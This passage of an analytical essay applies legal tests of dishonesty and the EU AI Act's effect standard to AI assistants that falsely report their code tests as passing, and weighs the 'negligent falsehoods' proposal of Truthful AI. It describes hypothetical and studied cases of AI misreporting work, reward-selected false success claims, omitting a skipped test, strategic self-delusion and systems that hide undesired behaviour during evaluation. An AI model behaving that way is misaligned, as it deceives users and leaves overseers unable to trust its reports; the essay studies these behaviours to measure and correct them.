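Some of the percentages also depend on difficult judgements about the assistant's state. Suppose that in 30 of the 120 version A cases, the assistant consistently answered neutral questions by saying that everything passed, which showed that it had misread the log. Those 30 reports are honest mistakes and belong with version D. The share under actual knowledge falls to 9%, and the share under recklessness falls to 53%. The share under negligence stays at 80%, because a careful assistant would have read the log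 correctly.

Each group also needs a different repair:

- For the 120 knowing falsehoods, the developer has to change the reward, so that an honest report of failure earns at least as much as a false report of success.
- The 60 avoided checks call for making the log part of the normal procedure and not marking the assistant down for what it finds there.
- The 380 baseless claims may need only a change to the surrounding software, which could reject any claim of success that has no test result attached. Raters would also have to accept "I have not run the tests" as a legitimate ending.
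- The 240 careless reports call for better working habits, and perhaps a tool that displays the name of the test file more prominently.
- For the other 200, somebody has to fix the test tool. Penalising the assistant for them would teach it to doubt results that are usually right.

A developer who looked only for knowing falsehoods would start with 120 reports and might never notice that the largest group, with 380 reports, is probably the easiest to fix.

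### A misleading habit with no record of falsity

Suppose the assistant habitually writes "all the tests pass" because raters approved of work that ended that way during training. When it writes the sentence, it has no internal representation of a test failing.

The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how training could produce something like this. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the program it wrote before training. The worse program still passed every test that the raters wrote, even though those tests were never used in training. Raters spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) but made more mistakes. All of this could happen without the model representing its programs as faulty.

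The actual knowledge and willful blindness standards do not cover the assistant with this habit, because it neither registers nor suspects a failure. Recklessness does not cover it either if the test requires serious doubts or awareness of a risk. Lord Herschell's test in *Derry* covers it, but would also cover any other false output of a program without beliefs.

Duff's idea of practical indifference is more selective, because it depends on whether the model could have spotted the falsehood. A tester could check this by giving the log and the report to a fresh copy of the model and asking whether the two are consistent. But even if the copy spots the contradiction, the result is evidence of how training shaped the model, not of what the model represented when it wrote the report.

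Scoring how purposeful a system's behaviour looks does not solve the problem. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes rating systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then averaging the five scores. An assistant that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest of the paper's five levels. That average would not suggest that the assistant anticipated that a rater would be misled. The measure is intended for deciding how much supervision a system needs, and nobody has yet validated it.

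Chiappetta and Mahari also warn of an "attribution failure", in which developers lack the required mental state and the system cannot bear legal duties. Treating the developer's knowledge as the model's would fill this gap only in some cases. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a model's work are human raters too, and the habit can fool them. General knowledge that training sometimes has this effect was not enough in *Walters*.

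Once the developer has compared reports with logs and found the model's habit of making such false claims, it is itself dishonest if it keeps the reward and goes on advertising that the assistant tests its work. The owner in *Armstrong v Strain* would likewise have been dishonest had he kept his agent ignorant on purpose. But the model works exactly as it did before the comparison, so a tester who used the developer's knowledge to classify the model's output would have to relabel the same sentence only because the developer had checked the logs.

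An effect test avoids this difficulty. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective "or the effect" of seriously distorting people's decisions, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the ban can cover a system that deceives people without any human intending it, such as one that learns deceptive techniques through reinforcement learning because they improve its performance. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

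Few false test reports would break this law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the threshold for significant harm is high, and an afternoon wasted on debugging would not meet it. The guidelines also suggest that a system may fall outside the ban if it misleads people only incidentally, through hallucination. This applies particularly when the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and when the system is not intended or used for sensitive purposes such as health care.

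A tester can separate a learned habit from an incidental error by comparing models trained with different rewards, as Wen and colleagues did. If false reports become more common when the reward depends on approval, but not when it depends on accuracy, training selected them. An effect test is better for this habit, as long as the tester adds that comparison. Without it, the test would group the habit with version E's broken tool.

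### The proposal to ban negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposed a standard that would also cover the habit. They wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. They described AI lies as falsehoods that are "actively selected for", which fits a habit created by a reward and does not require a belief. Negligent falsehoods are a broader category, which they thought would be easier to assess. In the count above, the standard would cover versions A to D, or 80% of the claims.

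One argument for a negligence test is that belief is hard to measure, as the experiments on lying show. Another is that training models to pass an honesty test could teach them convenient false beliefs. Suppose developers reward reports of success but penalise any report that contradicts the assistant's answers to neutral questions. The assistant could score well by admitting failures, but also by misreading doubtful logs as successes, so that its report and its neutral answers agree. *Truthful AI* calls this kind of false belief "strategic delusion". The deluded assistant would fail a negligence test but pass an honesty test, just as the House of Lords excused the prejudiced alderman in *Horrocks*.

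Training on approval may not usually produce delusion. In the marketplace experiment, RLHF damaged the link between the models' beliefs and their claims much more than it damaged the beliefs themselves. But that training didn't penalise dishonesty, so it put no pressure on the models' beliefs to change.

The proposal also makes developers responsible for relevant information they withhold from a system. Otherwise a company could withhold information about a product's faults from its AI sales assistant and let it praise the product in good faith.

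The most serious objection is that somebody has to decide what is true. *Truthful AI* warns that political interests could capture the evaluators and use the standard for censorship and propaganda. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online question session, a participant worried that politicians and chief executives inspired by the proposal might put more pressure on AI systems to believe falsehoods or to lie about what they believe. The objection is weaker if governments and platforms are going to police AI statements anyway, because a careful standard might then displace a worse one.

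Commenters in an Alignment Forum discussion of *Truthful AI* considered letting people choose among competing evaluators. One objected that this could divide the internet into camps, each with its own censorship, and suggested instead regulating systems optimised to persuade people. Such a rule would be hard to limit to propaganda tools. Rewarding a model for raters' approval partly rewards it for persuading them, so the rule might cover most chatbots.

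These objections have little force when the statement concerns a test result, because a log can show whether it is true. Later researchers have in effect kept the part of the proposal that doesn't need anyone to rule on disputed facts. Smyth and colleagues check only what agents claim about their own work. Yang and colleagues built an automatic detector that compares a report with the records made before it, without using any later challenge or admission. It scored 93.06% on a measure that averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims.

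A ban on negligent falsehoods still allows misleading truths, which an effect test would catch. For example, an assistant penalized for every careless falsehood could report that all 40 tests it ran passed, and not mention that it skipped the one most likely to fail.

The standard is also meant to rise as AI systems improve. This is sensible, but it makes rates from different years hard to compare, because a model may appear to get worse when only the standard has changed.

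### Where the comparison with people fails

A court has one event to explain, but a tester can restart the assistant from the same point 100 times, and may find that it reports the failure in 70 runs and claims success in 30. There may be no single answer to what the assistant believed in any one run, but the tester can still learn what changes the proportion of false reports. If it falls from 30% to 5% when approval no longer depends on the result, the prospect of approval influences the behaviour, even though nobody can say which individual reports it caused.

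Reruns are informative only if the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The European Commission's examples of deception include a system that learns to recognise an evaluation and stops its undesired behaviour until the evaluation ends.

The law also assumes that a speaker either believes a statement or does not. An assistant may say yes when asked whether every test passed, then name the failing test when asked for a list. A lawyer would suggest to a human witness that one of these answers was a lie, but a model may contradict itself because the two questions draw on different patterns in its training. Testers should record "no consistent answer" as a separate category, because counting these cases as knowledge or honest mistake would make the totals look more certain than they are.

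Legal penalties are meant to deter people who can foresee them. A model has no money or freedom to lose, and a penalty in training works by changing the model. A model's account of itself can still be biased even if it has nothing to fear. Blandfort and Pawar found that models estimated their own rate of harmful behaviours as 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the rate for AI agents in general.

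A penalty changes the model, so it can also make earlier measurements out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, that behaviour changed, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training. An assistant penalised for contradicting a log it has read might learn to report honestly or to stop reading logs. A developer who penalises the 120 knowing falsehoods should therefore repeat the whole count afterwards.
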